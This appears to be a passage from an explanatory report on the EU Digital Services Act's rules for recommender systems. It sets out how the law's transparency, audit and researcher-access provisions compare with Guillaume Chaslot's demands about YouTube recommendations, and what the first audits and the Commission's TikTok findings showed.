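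The claim is plausible but hard to interpret. "Consulted" could mean a private meeting with officials, or that AlgoTransparency filled in the same form as everyone else in the Commission's public consultation on the DSA, which closed on 8 September 2020 and drew answers from citizens, companies and campaign groups. Web searches turn up no confirmation of either. A thorough check would have to cover the consultation responses, the Commission's impact assessment and the European Parliament's hearings.

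The law resembles some of what Chaslot wanted, but that is weak evidence of his influence because others wanted the same things. *Our response to the European Commission’s planned Digital Services Act* (2020), a submission by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, also called for audits of algorithms and access to data. The text also changed after the Commission drafted it. Christel Schaldemose, who led Parliament's work on the law, wanted platforms to switch off personalised recommendations unless a user asked for them, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021). Her proposal failed, and the compromise required an option without profiling.

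### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, such as YouTube, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the Council of the EU's version of the adopted text, Article 27 requires the platforms it covers, including smaller ones, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must give at least the most significant criteria for suggesting something and the reasons for those criteria's relative importance. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

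Articles 34 and 35 require the company to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including how the design of its recommender system affects them. It must then reduce those risks, which may include changing the recommender system. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. Falsehood isn't listed, so a flat-earth video matters under these articles only if it contributes to one of these risks.

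Article 37 makes the company pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors all relevant data. If their opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to respond to their recommendations, and it may reject one if it explains why. Article 42 requires it to publish its risk assessment, its countermeasures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public version but must give regulators the full version.

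Regulators can also demand the data they need to check compliance, and an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tests it (Article 40). The Commission can inspect a company's premises and question its staff about its algorithms (Article 69), or order access to its databases and bring in outside experts (Article 72). It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, and up to 1% for giving it misleading information.

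### How often did YouTube recommend one video in France last month?

This is Chaslot's Parkland question, moved to France. Most of the DSA's provisions wouldn't bring the answer to the person asking.

| Provision | Could it produce the number? | Who would get it? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27: main parameters | No, it covers general criteria | Nobody | No |
| Article 38: option without profiling | No | Nobody | No |
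| Articles 34, 35 and 42: risk reports | Only if YouTube chose to include it | Regulators and readers of the report | Yes, unless YouTube cut it as confidential |
| Article 37: audit | Yes, if the auditor needed it | The auditor | Only if the auditor put it in the public report |
| Articles 40, 69 and 72: regulators' powers | Yes, if it helped them check compliance | The Commission or, under Article 40, Ireland's regulator | Not normally |
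| Article 40: vetted researchers | Yes, for research on systemic risks | The researchers | Probably, when they publish |
| Article 40: data already public | No, because YouTube doesn't display the count | Nobody | No |

Vetted researchers have the best chance of making the number public. A researcher at a French university could apply through Arcom, which would make an initial assessment and forward it to Ireland's regulator, because Google runs YouTube in the EU through an Irish company. The applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, protect the data and show that the research needs them. YouTube would then have 15 days to object, either because it doesn't have the data or because releasing them would endanger its security or trade secrets. Any objection would have to include an alternative, and the Irish regulator would have 15 days to decide.

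A video that gave false voting instructions before an election would be a strong case for such a request, but mere curiosity about a video would not justify one. The researcher also has to publish the results free of charge, but they would appear long after the month in question.

The answer would be much easier to get if the video were an advertisement. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements until a year after each one last ran. The archive must show how many people each advertisement reached in total, with figures by country for the groups it targeted. YouTube has far more videos than advertisements, but it could start by publishing the reach of the few thousand videos it recommends most.

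### Which of his demands the law meets

The DSA doesn't require public recommendation counts, which were Chaslot's clearest demand.

Article 27 comes closer to making platforms disclose the goal of their systems. The "most significant" criteria could include the goal, but the article doesn't mention goals. A platform might explain that its suggestions depend on watch history, location and a video's popularity without stating that the system ranks videos by how long people are likely to watch. Gahntz and Pershan point out in Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) that the article is written for users, while experts need to know what metrics a system optimises. Such disclosure is feasible, since they cite the German public broadcaster ZDF, which has published formal definitions of the metrics behind its recommendations.

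The law is largely consistent with Chaslot's view that platforms should not decide what they share, since a regulator settles disputes over vetted researchers' requests. His own project, AlgoTransparency, would probably find it harder to benefit, because a vetted researcher must belong to a university or similar research organisation. But non-profit groups can ask for data already public on a platform. Suggestions shown to a visitor who isn't logged in arguably count as public, so AlgoTransparency might be able to replace its crawler with a data feed, though it would still lack the total number of recommendations.

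Chaslot wanted users to control the recommendation system. They can now refuse profiling on the largest platforms, but Gahntz and Pershan note that the choice is only yes or no. Users can't choose which data the system may use or, as Chaslot suggested, ask for videos that other viewers found helpful.

The DSA does not adopt his proposal that a company should be responsible as a publisher for what it promotes. It keeps the European rule that a platform isn't liable for a user's illegal post if the platform doesn't know about the post or removes it promptly after finding out. AlgorithmWatch had asked the Commission to keep limited liability, so campaigners who agreed with Chaslot about audits and data didn't necessarily agree with him about liability. The law goes further on audits than anything he is known to have asked for.

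### What the first auditors checked

Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that auditors had skipped many of the most important duties. Ernst & Young left 14 provisions out of its conclusions on Facebook, including those on systemic risk, and KPMG also skipped the risk provisions for TikTok. Ernst & Young explained that the Commission was investigating the company and might hold significant contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits this. FTI Consulting, which audited X during a similar investigation, did cover the risk provisions and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments.

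Ernst & Young examined YouTube's risk assessment, but mostly checked that the company had followed a procedure. It gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag and replies that such doubts are a reason to test an algorithm.

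That is a little harsh on the YouTube audit. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), Chapman compared how auditors of six platforms handled Articles 27 and 38, and considered YouTube's audit the most robust in checking outcomes. Its auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. Facebook's audit appeared to rest mainly on documents, and X's auditor cut back its planned tests because it lacked experts.

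In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) object that the YouTube auditors gave no measure of how much the settings mattered. The auditors' statement that the options "influence the main parameters" would be true whether switching off personalisation changed two of 20 suggestions or 18 of them.

Solarova and colleagues compared about 180 pages of audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ. TikTok's auditors admitted they couldn't establish whether its controls had worked throughout the period, because the recommender system kept changing, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube received positive conclusions on claims that had no supporting statistics. If this pattern continues, auditors who admit what they don't know will give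 worse results to the companies that pay them and can replace them.

Definitions were also a problem. TikTok took "main parameters" to mean "broad categories of signals", and the YouTube audit did not define the term. Ernst & Young's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so the auditors compared Facebook's conduct with Facebook's own reading of vague terms. The think tank interface had warned that without concrete guidelines the law could encourage "audit-washing", meaning audits that make a platform look accountable without testing it properly.

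Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the audit reports, and confidential annexes may describe better tests. All three studies cover the first round of audits, so they don't show whether later ones improved. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the recommender system responds. This is close to AlgoTransparency's method, except that auditors could combine it with the company's internal data.

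### The Commission's questions and its findings on TikTok

On 2 October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok what parameters their recommender systems use and how these systems amplify risks to elections, mental health and minors, according to Reuters' *EU requests info from YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok on content algorithms* (2024). It also asked what the companies were doing to avoid promoting illegal drugs and hate speech. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that they had until 15 November to respond. These questions are close to those Chaslot had been asking, except that the accounts of the request mention parameters and not counts for individual videos.

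A year later the Commission questioned YouTube again, this time about age checks and content that promotes eating disorders (European Commission, *Commission scrutinises safeguards for minors on Snapchat, YouTube, Apple App Store*, 2025). Neither request was a finding that YouTube had broken the law.

The Commission has gone much further with TikTok. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against the app's "addictive design", which includes infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a system that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about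 sadness, isolation or body image.

Chaslot would recognise the mechanism, but he worried mainly about false and divisive videos. The Commission is concerned about repetition, which can harm someone even if each video is accurate and follows TikTok's rules.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok's published risk report contains little information about what users receive after a first video on a sensitive subject, or how often similar videos follow. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that includes long sessions, repetitive content and comparing oneself with others. It rated the risk "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after them.

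TikTok's main countermeasure is to break up series of similar videos, but the report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Removal figures don't show whether a teenager was shown 40 permitted videos about weight loss in an evening. A count of how often similar videos follow one another would be much more useful to a regulator.

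TikTok disputes the November findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which cites The Record. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine and an order to change the feed. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and complains that the company has so far escaped far-reaching consequences. The group argues that the Commission could already intervene, and Article 70 does allow temporary orders in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to users.

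The Commission can complete a case. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal overview updated in October 2026, refers to a first non-compliance decision, which Peers had analysed in December 2025.

### YouTube without profiling

On 10 March 2026, EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, filed a complaint against YouTube with the Belgian regulator. EDRi argues that YouTube's option without profiling isn't a real alternative, because users have to go through several layers of settings to turn off the default recommendations, and then get a blank screen and lose their watch history. It wants a working replacement that is easy to reach from the front page and separate from the watch history, and it asks the regulator to consider fines. Its announcement doesn't include a reply from YouTube.

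EDRi's reading of Article 38 seems better than the argument YouTube could make, that a blank page satisfies the letter of the article because it doesn't use profiling. The article requires an option "for each of their recommender systems", and a page that recommends nothing is hardly a version of one. YouTube's auditors had compared results before and after switching off profiling. A blank page would pass that test if they checked only whether the results changed.

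Holznagel describes a similar oversight at Facebook and Instagram. Campaigners had complained that the choice of a feed without profiling didn't last, but the auditor didn't mention this as a problem.

YouTube's blank page is close to what Chaslot proposed in 2019, which was to delete the recommendations. But he wanted YouTube to do this for everyone, and few people are likely to find a setting deep in a menu. The Belgian regulator can ask the European Commission to take up the complaint.

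### Researchers' access in late 2026

Researchers' legal rights to the data are clearer than their ability to get it in practice. In September 2026, Bruns summarised a Hamburg talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). By his account, Article 40 is helpful but "not a perfect solution", and it remains somewhat unclear whether the DSA's rules have had good results.

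One difficulty is that neither the DSA nor the Commission's supplementary rules define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymised figures from datasets they have chosen in advance. This hinders researchers who want to examine the videos or what particular users experienced. It would matter less for Chaslot's counts, which are already aggregated and anonymous, unless YouTube left them out of the datasets it offers.
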